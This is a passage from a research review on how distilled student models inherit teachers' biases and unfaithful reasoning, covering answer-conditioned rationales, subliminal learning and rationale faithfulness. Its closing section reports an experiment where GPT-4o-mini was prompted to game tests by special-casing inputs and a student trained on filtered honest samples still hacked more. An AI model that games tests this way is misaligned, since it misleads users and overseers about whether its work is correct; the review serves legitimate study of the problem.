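Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, report something similar from on-policy distillation in which the teacher saw a reference solution and the student did not. The student began to appeal to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. The researchers prove that the student's best strategy is again to match the average teacher, and they attribute the behaviour to noise. Each training sample pushes the student towards the particular solution behind it, and these pushes average to zero but may not cancel over a real training run. The average itself may also explain part of the effect, because the teacher had a solution for every problem, so a tendency to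 cite one would survive the averaging.

### Small models trained on arithmetic

The training loss does not determine how a student arrives at its answers. If every rationale in the training set supports the answer it accompanies, a student that uses its rationale to reach the answer fits the data as well as one that works out the answer directly from the question and writes the rationale anyway.

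In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested which of these emerges by training very small language models from scratch on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. A typical example has the question 2 × 9 − 19, the intermediate step 18 − 19 and the answer 96. In a chosen share of examples, they replaced a number in the step with a random one but kept the final answer. They also corrupted a separate share of the questions. After training, they swapped the model's own step for a random one and checked whether its answer changed.

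Models trained on clean data used the step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because getting the answer from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the question. When they made the question harder relative to the step, models kept using the step at higher noise levels. Above a critical noise level, models began to ignore it. In one run, with 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, the model at first relied on the step and was right about 90% of the time. With longer training, it switched to computing answers from the question and reached about 99%, which made its written reasoning less faithful.

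By analogy, a few rationalised samples might leave a student's reasoning intact, while a somewhat larger share could make its answers stop depending on its reasoning steps. The switching point for a three-layer arithmetic model is no guide to what that share would be for a fine-tuned language model.

The same researchers also tested shortcuts, which they compare to a professor's suggested answer. The last operation in this version is multiplication by a number c, and some values of c make the answer easier to guess. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 regardless of the intermediate step. On questions with these values, models more often gave a right answer after a wrong step, and changing the step affected their predictions less than it did across the full test set. So models skipped reasoning more often when a shortcut was available.

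This is relevant to filtered training data, where a suggestion does help predict the answer. It does not test inheritance, because no biased teacher wrote the examples and it compares two sets of questions rather than students with different training.

Unfaithful rationales can also be temporary. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on invented facts and on questions that combine them, such as which of three people is tallest. Every rationale in the training data was correct. Partway through training, the models gave many right answers after steps that were missing or wrong. The gap between how often the answer was right and how often both the answer and the steps were right grew, then closed. On harder tasks, it peaked higher and closed later. The researchers warn that training that goes through the data only once may end while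 the gap is still wide.

The two studies disagree about what longer training does, probably because their data differ. More training made the rationale and the answer more consistent when the steps were correct, but less consistent when enough of the steps were corrupted. In both cases, the models moved towards whatever pattern best predicted the text. A student that stops training early may therefore write unfaithful rationales even if its teacher's were sound, which is another reason to compare it with a copy trained for equally long on text from an unbiased source.

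### Teachers and students with the same starting weights

A trait can also pass through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same model, trained on the numbers without the prompt, then showed a stronger preference for owls. They also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Let d be the change from the starting weights to the teacher's, and let the matrix J record how each output responds to each weight. The student's step is proportional to JᔀJd, and its overlap with d is proportional to |Jd|², which cannot be negative. The theorem covers only a single step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step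 Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found a weak positive overlap on 78% of steps in training small image classifiers. The argument fails for models from different families, because they have no common starting point from which to measure d and their outputs respond to their weights in different ways. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained students to recognise digits using only a teacher's unrelated outputs. Accuracy was 75% with shared starting weights but 10%, no better than chance, with different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer between different language models, but it was far weaker than between copies of one model. The theorem could therefore apply to a loop like *STaR*'s, where a model trains on rationales from a fine-tuned version of itself, but it gives no guarantee for a Qwen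 or Llama student that learns from DeepSeek-R1.

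## Experiments that alter the rationale: does the student's answer depend on it?

A cue can bias a teacher's answer by influencing its reasoning or by determining the answer directly, and a bias could reach a student's answer in the same two ways. On the *written route*, the student learns to write slanted rationales, and its answers follow from them. On the *direct route*, it learns to produce the biased answer directly from the prompt and would give that answer after almost any rationale.

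The routes require different remedies. A developer can edit the training rationales, for example by masking the tokens on which teachers with different biases disagree, or by cutting the line that states the answer. But if the training answers still agree with users' suggestions too often, a student can learn that pattern even when the rationales show no bias. To block this direct route, the developer has to change the prompts or answers, or train the student to base its answers on the reasoning it writes.

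*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a rationale that led to an answer and one written afterwards to justify it can look the same, so researchers alter the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava took rationales that omitted a cue and replaced them with three dots. More than 20% of answers changed in many of their settings, and about 60% did in one.

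In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) compared how much a model's answer depends on the rationale and how much it depends directly on the question. They swapped one or the other for its counterpart from a slightly different problem. On arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points when only the rationale changed and by 1 point when only the question did. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 and 30 points, respectively. The relative influence of the rationale and the question therefore differs between models, even on the same task.

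Most of the experiments on students include no biasing cue and measure only accuracy. They can show how a bias could pass from teacher to student, but not whether it would.

### Rationales placed after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) asked why training on rationales helps small students. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, both the questions and their correct answers, and it wrote short rationales. They trained three students on these, with the rationale either before or after the answer. They also tried shuffling the rationales' words, or keeping only 15 key tokens out of an average of 36. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%.

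| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

A student that answers first can't use its written rationale to reach the answer. Its gain of 4 to 8 points over training on answers alone must therefore come from a change in how it gets from question to answer. So training on rationales can affect how a student answers directly, as well as how it answers after writing out its reasoning. When the rationales follow the answer in training, they can have this effect even if their words don't form an argument.

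The choice of words still matters. GPT-2 scored 63.8% when trained with fifteen words chosen only for their similarity to the answer, barely above training on answers alone. Wadhwa and colleagues found the useful tokens by estimating how much each one contributed to the answer of a student that reasons first. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, these included the answer letter and words such as "strength" and "faster". If a cue changes which words of this kind a teacher uses, fixing the logic of its rationales might leave much of the cue's influence in place. This is a guess, because nobody inserted slanted words in this experiment.

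### Long reasoning is less forgiving

Shuffling does more damage when a student needs its rationale to solve the problem. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on four tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on solutions with all their steps shuffled eliminated the gain, leaving accuracy at 56.1%. Errors within the steps lowered accuracy much less. The student reached 63.1% after training on solutions that ended in wrong answers, and 62.0% after training on correct solutions with 70% of their digits replaced by random ones.

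Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found a similar tolerance for wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained some students on the 22,222 correct solutions and others on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On new problems, students trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers, since one with 4 billion parameters solved 13.1% of its training problems before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong answers to them.

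A bias might still carry over to the student, because it pushes many answers the same way, while arithmetic slips differ from one problem to the next.

The difference between commonsense questions and mathematics probably comes from how much work the answer takes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) argues that models struggle to produce a hard conclusion before writing out the reasoning for it, so rationales that put conclusions first are difficult to learn from. A user's suggested answer is an exception, because copying a letter from the prompt is easy however hard the question is. The student can therefore give a suggested answer without using its rationale, even in tasks where it otherwise depends on one.

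Cutting rationales short can also hurt a student more than removing them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained to carry out tasks on websites succeeded 41.5% of the time with its teacher's full reasoning in the training data and 33.6% with the reasoning removed. The rate was 31.0% when each block of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, and 26.8% when it was cut off after 250. A developer who deletes only suspicious passages could therefore end up with a less capable student than one who deletes the rationales entirely.

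### Right answers after wrong steps

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) paired right answers with deliberately wrong rationales to see how well a student can do by the direct route alone. Each rationale had two parts, the type of question and the relevant fact from a passage. A program filled in both, so the researchers could make them right or wrong and check what the students later wrote.

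One question asked where else a man worked while employed at Haigazian University. Students trained on wrong rationales named the wrong time relation and an irrelevant job, either in Lisbon or at an air force college, depending on the model. The Llama student still gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct rationales | Wrong rationales |
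|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Simple stories | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

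Students trained on correct rationales did better in four of the seven comparisons, and students trained on wrong rationales did better in three. Among the small students trained on wrong rationales, Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between getting the rationale right and getting the answer right. The test statistics were 0.34 for one model and 2.93 for the other, against a significance threshold of 3.84. Their conclusion that the two are independent is too strong, because the test could have missed a modest link in the second model.

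Even so, these students learned to give answers that their rationales didn't support. Editing a biased teacher's rationales while keeping its answers would do the reverse, putting sound reasoning before biased answers, and a student could presumably learn that too. But the experiment makes the direct route look stronger than it may be in practice. Every rationale in the altered sets was wrong, so a student had to ignore them to fit the answers. The rationales were also short and followed a template, and the passage usually supplied the answer.

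### Training a student to follow its rationale

Wang and colleagues introduced a method called SCOTT in 2023 to keep the student from answering without using the rationale. They had read 100 rationales by GPT-3 and judged that 37% failed to justify the answer. They argued that a student trained on such text learns that answers don't depend on rationales. SCOTT changes both how the teacher writes rationales and how the student trains on them.

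The teacher sees a question q with its right answer a* and writes a rationale one token at a time. Ordinarily it would pick the most probable token at each step. In *contrastive decoding*, it also computes the probabilities it would give if the answer were a′, which is either wrong or blank. It then picks the token t with the highest score:

score(t) = log P(t | q, a*, earlier tokens) + log [P(t | q, a*, earlier tokens) ÷ P(t | q, a′, earlier tokens)]

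The second term favours tokens that the right answer makes more likely. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.30 whichever answer the teacher sees, while token B has a probability of 0.20 with the right answer and 0.05 with a wrong one. Using natural logarithms, A scores −1.20 and B scores −0.22, so the teacher writes B.

One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Ordinary decoding produced the rationale that the back is not a fruit, while contrastive decoding, which contrasts the answer with a wrong one, produced a rationale about needing the spine for support. On a set of yes-or-no questions, human raters judged that 48% of the rationales from ordinary decoding supported the answer, compared with 63% from contrastive decoding.

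The student's training adds a *counterfactual loss*. The teacher writes a second rationale, r′, arguing for a wrong answer as if it were right. The student reads the question and r′, and trains to give that wrong answer:

L = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, r′, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens of the wrong answer, so the student isn't trained to write r′. A keyword marks these examples, and the total loss adds their loss to the ordinary loss for correct rationales and answers. Because the same question now appears with different answers, the student has to use the rationale to tell which one to give.

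To measure faithfulness, the researchers trained another model to predict the student's answers:

faithfulness = accuracy given the question and rationale − accuracy given the question alone

Contrastive decoding generally raised this score, and the counterfactual loss raised it further. Accuracy was about the same as with other ways of distilling rationales. Students trained on human-written rationales were slightly more accurate, but their answers depended little on the rationales they wrote. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in one such student's rationales, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, apparently because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

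Paul and colleagues later used a similar counterfactual loss with two small models, one to write the rationale and the other to answer from it. They report accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than with standard fine-tuning, and a gain of 4.5 points on a test of whether answers changed with the rationale.

SCOTT's counterfactual loss trains the student to follow its rationale even when it leads to a wrong answer. If a user's suggestion biases the student's rationale, a student trained this way should follow it at least as readily as any other student would. SCOTT could help more when a suggestion affects the answer directly, without changing the rationale, but Wang and colleagues did not test this because their prompts contained no suggestions.

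Contrastive decoding also depends on the answers given to the teacher. Wang and colleagues took these from an answer key. A developer without one might instead supply the teacher's own biased answers, and the method would then produce more persuasive arguments for those answers.

### Better answers from worse reasoning

A student's rationales may get worse even when its answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 rationales that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, based on its most common answer in 64 attempts at each test question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. A judge model checked each step of one rationale per question for factual errors, and the share of steps with an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written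 them, and each found that this share rose by about 13 percentage points.

Only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps contained errors, so the student did not simply copy its faults. Training on a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised the student's error rate less, to 41.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to sound like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. Studies of inheritance should therefore allow that flaws in a student's rationales may not come from the teacher.

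Answers could improve because a small change in the student's responses can change the vote. The vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the right option had already been the student's second most common answer. Many false claims also concern options that the student rejects anyway. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate in its rationales still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so a filter for correct answers would keep these rationales.

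About 4% of the training rationales came from a teacher that had seen the right answer. Removing them cut the average increase in errors on a subset of questions from 16.0 to 11.8 points. In mathematics, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the harm from such rationales to those that state the known answer early.

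The researchers also checked whether the student was choosing an answer before justifying it. They interrupted its rationales at successive steps and measured the probability it gave to the answer it would eventually choose. Before any reasoning, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 after distillation. Its lowest point during the reasoning was 0.69 in the original model and 0.49 after distillation. Distillation therefore seems to have made the student's answers depend more on its rationales, even as those rationales became less accurate. But a starting probability of 0.64 among four options is still high, so the student could still often be choosing its answer without relying on the rationale.

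The rise in errors did not occur on a set of school science questions, where rationales are short and closely tied to the answer. It also did not occur with Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker at medicine and whose error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1% after training.

### Cues in distilled students

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, provide more direct evidence about cues. They asked three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, along with ordinary chat models and reasoning models, for an answer before and after writing a rationale. The distilled students changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the chat models and 24% for the reasoning models.

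They then added a cue to the question, either a professor's suggestion or an answer hidden in the metadata, and tracked the probability of the cued answer as the rationale grew. In the reasoning models, this probability was usually high from the start and stayed there, as expected if the cue acted on the answer directly. In two of the distilled students, it often rose during the rationale, even when the rationale never acknowledged using the cue. This suggests that an unstated bias can affect a distilled student's answer through its written rationale, so editing the rationale might change the answer.

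However, the climb often came at the very end. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the student needed the whole rationale, but the last step may state the answer and the student may just copy it. The experiment also doesn't show where the bias came from, because it includes no copy of the student trained on an unbiased teacher.

If a student's answer depends on the written reasoning, the student might also inherit its teacher's tendency to give more weight to certain sentences. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and their student was Llama-3.2-3B. They had both models read 128 of the teacher's rationales and ranked the sentences in each by how much attention they received from later sentences. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier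 text as it processes new text.

The correlation between the two rankings rose after distillation, from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general knowledge questions. The overlap between the models' five top-ranked sentences also rose, from 0.33 to 0.41 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.31 in general knowledge, where 1 means identical sets. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement existed before training. They also didn't train a student on a different teacher's rationales, so practice with long reasoning of any kind could explain the increase.

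## Experiments in which only the teacher sees the answer or hint

Some experiments put something in the teacher's prompt, such as the right answer or an instruction to cheat, and leave it out of the student's. Developers often do this for reasons unrelated to bias. When a teacher answers a question incorrectly, showing it the right answer is an easy way to get a rationale that will pass a correctness filter.

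### STaR's repair step

The practice goes back at least to *STaR*. Zelikman and colleagues found that training only on the model's own successful rationales eventually stalls, because the model gets no help with the questions it can't yet answer. For each failed question, they marked the right option in the prompt with the word "CORRECT" and asked the model for a rationale in its usual style. They deleted the mark before training, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". An *answer-conditioned rationale* is one that a model writes after being shown the answer and asked to reach it.

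An ordinary rationale r is drawn from p(r | q), where q is the question, while the repair step draws from p(r | q, a\*), where a\* is the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues thought the second distribution might be better to search, since a model that knows the answer can favour steps that lead to it. But the student never sees a\*, so it trains on steps that it may have no way of choosing for itself.

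On CommonsenseQA, the repair step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, and repaired rationales made up about a tenth of the final training set. On school mathematics problems, where the step added very few samples, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. These comparisons mix two effects, because the repaired samples came from a different kind of prompt and also covered harder questions that the model would otherwise never have trained on. The extra questions might have helped even if the rationales did some harm.

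### The same problems with the answer shown or hidden

Jungseob Lee and colleagues separated these effects in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also gave the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts, with one correct rationale per problem from each. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on each set of rationales.

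The training prompts for both copies contained only the problem. The teacher, problems, final answers and training recipe were the same, and both sets of rationales had passed the same correctness filter. Few other experiments come as close to a matched test of inheritance, although this one mainly measures accuracy, not a bias rate.

| Test | Teacher didn't see the answer | Teacher saw the answer | Difference before rounding |
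|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, science) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own ordinary rationales barely changed that score, so almost all of the 16.2-point gap between the two kinds of training is damage from the answer-conditioned rationales. The gap was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in each of three training runs. It was zero on the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels and around 20 points on the two hardest.

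The shorter length of the answer-conditioned rationales doesn't explain the damage. A model that can see the answer writes less, and these rationales had a median of about 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for the ordinary ones. When the researchers cut the ordinary rationales to the same length and trained a third copy on them, that copy still scored 95.0%.

The same thing happened in programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution and the filter was a set of tests. Students whose teacher had seen the reference solution solved 58.8% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 68.3% for the other students, although every solution in both training sets had passed its tests. The result varied more between runs than in mathematics.

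### The instruction and the early answer

The answer-conditioned prompt contains both the answer and a request that the teacher argue towards it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer and changed only the request.

| Instruction that accompanied the answer | MATH-500 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches this answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch, and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
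| Neutral instruction, labelled "final-check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, labelled "out-of-band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore came from the request. The losses for the two neutral instructions may be slightly understated, because those students were trained under a modified setup in which a student trained on ordinary rationales scored 96.2% in a single run. Against that score, the losses would be about 2 points.

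A user who writes "I think it's B" suggests an answer without asking the teacher to argue for it. In that respect, the remark is more like the neutral instructions than the harmful request for an argument, and it might affect the training data much less if the teacher doesn't argue for B unasked. Teachers sometimes do argue for a suggested answer unasked, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 did, so the harm from a suggestion would depend on how readily the particular teacher does this.

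The researchers also looked for the part of the text that caused the harm. They measured how often the right answer first appeared in the opening fifth of a rationale. This *early-answer rate* was 47.4% when the teacher knew the answer it had to reach and 26.6% when it didn't. The second figure is well above zero because some problems can be solved quickly, and a model can spend the rest of its rationale checking the answer.

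They then split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that gave the answer early and 497 that gave it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. As controls, they trained two more students on ordinary rationales for the same two groups of problems.

| Problems | Ordinary rationales | Answer-conditioned rationales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 438 with an early answer | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
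| The 497 without one | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

Averaged over three training runs, answer-conditioned rationales with an early answer lowered scores by 16.9 points more than those without one. The two groups contain different problems, and an early answer is more common on some problems regardless of the prompt. However, the controls scored almost the same, so the choice of problems accounts for very little of the difference.

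In the last step, the researchers deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 early-answer rationales. This removed about 1.4% of a typical rationale. A student trained on the edited text scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points, or 83%.

Most of the damage therefore came from answers stated too early in the text, which a developer with an answer key can search for. Two smaller losses are a better guide to influence that leaves no such trace. A loss of 5.2 points remained after the deletion, and the rationales without an early answer had caused a loss of 8.6 points before any deletion. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers deleted only the first statement of the answer, so later repetitions could still have done some harm, and a rationale that gives the answer a quarter of the way through counts as one without an early answer.

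### Other students and other teachers

In the main experiment, the teacher and student start from the same weights, the condition under which traits can pass through unrelated text. Lee and colleagues therefore also had teachers from two other model families write the rationales for Qwen3-8B. Showing the answers to Nemotron, a teacher from the Llama family, lowered the student's MATH-500 accuracy from 94.0% to 79.2%. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.8%. Shared starting weights can't explain losses this large, so the student must have picked up something from the text's content.

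Results varied much more between runs for a smaller student. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales, lost an average of 6.9 points, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. The average is too uncertain to show whether small students are more or less vulnerable than large ones.

Teachers also differ in how they react to a visible answer. The researchers trained eight reasoning models on their own rationales and compared the points each model lost with the rise in its early-answer rate when it could see the answer. The correlation was 0.96. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rate did not rise, and it lost only 1.2 points. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose by 26.2 points, and it lost 29.8. For Nemotron, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. The sample is small, and the researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its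 trained copies broke down and solved almost nothing. Still, measuring the rise in a teacher's early-answer rate is a way to screen it before training any student on it, and a similar check could work for other cues.

Training on full sets of answer-conditioned rationales is a harsher test than most developers' practice, which is to use them only for questions the model failed. To imitate *STaR*, the researchers kept ordinary rationales where Qwen3-8B had succeeded and added answer-conditioned ones where it had failed. The added rationales made up 45.8% of the combined set and lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. The same step lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 1.5 points. GPT-J had gained from this step in 2022, but it was a far weaker model with more to learn from extra questions. Its largest gain over the basic loop's final accuracy came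 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

### What the students learned to do

The students never saw an answer in their prompts, so an early answer in their own writing has to be a guess or the product of quick work. Lee and colleagues measured how often each student's final answer appeared in the first fifth of its rationale on MATH-500:

| Model | All problems | The 387 problems that all three solved |
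|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 37.1% |
| Trained on ordinary rationales | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Trained on answer-conditioned rationales | 48.7% | 45.2% |

With the early-answer rate in place of the bias rate, the inheritance formula gives 12.2 points. Compared with the rates before training, most of this difference comes from an increase in one copy, not a decrease in the other. Seeing the answer had raised the teacher's own rate by 20.8 points, so a bit more than half of that effect reappeared in the student.

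The true gap is probably smaller. Students trained on answer-conditioned rationales wrote about 29% more text on the test, so the first fifth of their rationales covers more words. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on problems the students had solved shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

That extra length is odd, because these students had trained on the shorter rationales. The researchers suggest that the students never learned to look for an unknown answer, and so kept writing without settling on one. They reached the length limit without producing a usable answer in 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for students trained on ordinary rationales. When both kinds of student finished, those trained on answer-conditioned rationales were still 9.5 points less accurate.

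Of the three things a student could inherit, this is closest to the habit of arguing towards a conclusion already chosen. The right answers differed from problem to problem, which rules out a fixed preference, and the test problems contained no cue for the student to respond to. But an early answer doesn't prove that the student has this habit, because it might write down a quick guess, test it and give it up if it fails. Telling the two apart would require changing the early answer in a student's rationale and seeing whether the final answer changed too.

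### No loss on multiple-choice questions

Showing the teacher the answer did no measurable harm on multiple-choice questions, which researchers usually use to measure cue-driven bias. On both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, the difference between the two students was within the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues explain that choosing an option requires little derivation, so a student that has become worse at deriving answers does no worse on these questions.

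The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. All the training problems were mathematics with free-form answers, so the multiple-choice tests differed in both subject and format. GPQA-Diamond also contains physics and chemistry questions that take several steps to solve. A student trained on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions might behave differently. The result for *STaR* doesn't show whether it would, because *STaR* also added extra questions.

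More importantly, a student's bias could change without changing its score. The test questions contained no suggestions, so two students could both get 54% of MMLU right yet differ widely in how often they gave way to a user who proposed a wrong option. Because guessing early barely lowers accuracy on these questions, a student could even have picked up that habit without a drop in its score. The early-answer rates above were measured only on mathematics.

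### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

Even if an early answer causes the problem, telling the teacher not to mention it can make the problem worse, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They took 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with a finished response, and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write the reasoning that might have led to the response. One version of the prompt only asked for the reasoning, and another told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

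The researchers measured the influence of the visible response in several ways. The simplest was a count of how many of its distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. A subtler one, which they call *trajectory anchoring*, compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the response in its prompt:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(without the response) − H(with the response)]

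H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 2 bits when four words are equally likely to come next and 1 bit when only two are. A response that narrows the choice from four words to two therefore adds 1 bit to the score at that token. The reasoning can score high without containing any words from the response.

Telling the teacher to hide the response reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring, meaning the reasoning depended more on something the student couldn't see. Students trained on this reasoning also did worse than students whose teacher wasn't given this instruction. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to people trying not to think of something, who have to keep it in mind to avoid it, though this analogy is speculative.

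Their result seems to conflict with that of Lee and colleagues, who recovered most of the lost accuracy by asking the teacher to hold the answer back until the end. But Lee and colleagues also told the teacher to work out the solution from scratch, which gave it another way to reach the answer. Forbidding the teacher to mention the answer does not, by itself, change its method. The tasks also differ, since many chatbot questions, unlike mathematics problems, have no derivation to find.

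Peng and colleagues' proposed remedy also gives the teacher something other than the response to follow. The teacher first writes an outline of the reasoning in general terms, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then fills it in. The teacher can see the response throughout, but all their measures of its influence fell. Students trained with a refined version of the method scored up to 10 points higher than students whose teachers were told to hide the response.

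Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an unstated bias, because a search of the text would miss the influence. The same measurement would work for a user's suggestion. A developer could take a rationale that never mentions the suggestion and compare the teacher's uncertainty at each token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which developers who distil from closed models often can't access.

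A teacher that scores the student's text can also be shown the answer. In one probe, *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaces the right answer in such a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and has the teacher write a full solution. Teachers shown an answer gave the wrong answer from the prompt four to five times as often as teachers steered with a learned prompt instead. Students gained 0.3 points in mathematics from teachers shown the answer, compared with 8.1 from the others. The researchers conclude that the student inherits a pattern of working backwards from the answer. But they ran the probe only on teachers, and the small gain could also mean that the teachers' scores contained little useful information.

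### Honest code written under a prompt to game the tests

In the experiments described so far, the hidden part of the prompt was a correct answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an August 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout instead hid an encouragement to misbehave. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test, so a model can pass it only by *hacking*, which here means writing code that treats that test's input as a special case.

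The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions, each with a rationale, under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers removed every hack. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, had a language model judge the results, and then inspected the data by hand, which turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They ended up with 146 samples.
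3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples with the encouraging prompt deleted.

The student hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A second copy, trained on the same 146 samples with the encouraging prompt left in, hacked less often than before. Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt.

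None of the samples contains a hack, so a student that imitated them perfectly would never hack. The student must have picked up something from the rationales and extended it to its answers. Most likely, it learned to think about passing the tests, and its code then followed its reasoning more consistently than the teacher's code did in the filtered samples. In that case, the bias again passed through the written reasoning, but this time the training data contained no biased answers.

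The two copies don't quite make a test of inheritance. They trained on identical text and differed only in their prompts, so the comparison shows what deleting the encouragement does. An unbiased source would have been honest solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote without any encouragement. Training on those would presumably have reduced hacking, and in that case the rise over the untrained model understates the effect of the rationales. (Researchers have also swapped prompts in the opposite direction, to reduce misbehaviour.)

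### How much of the influence was visible

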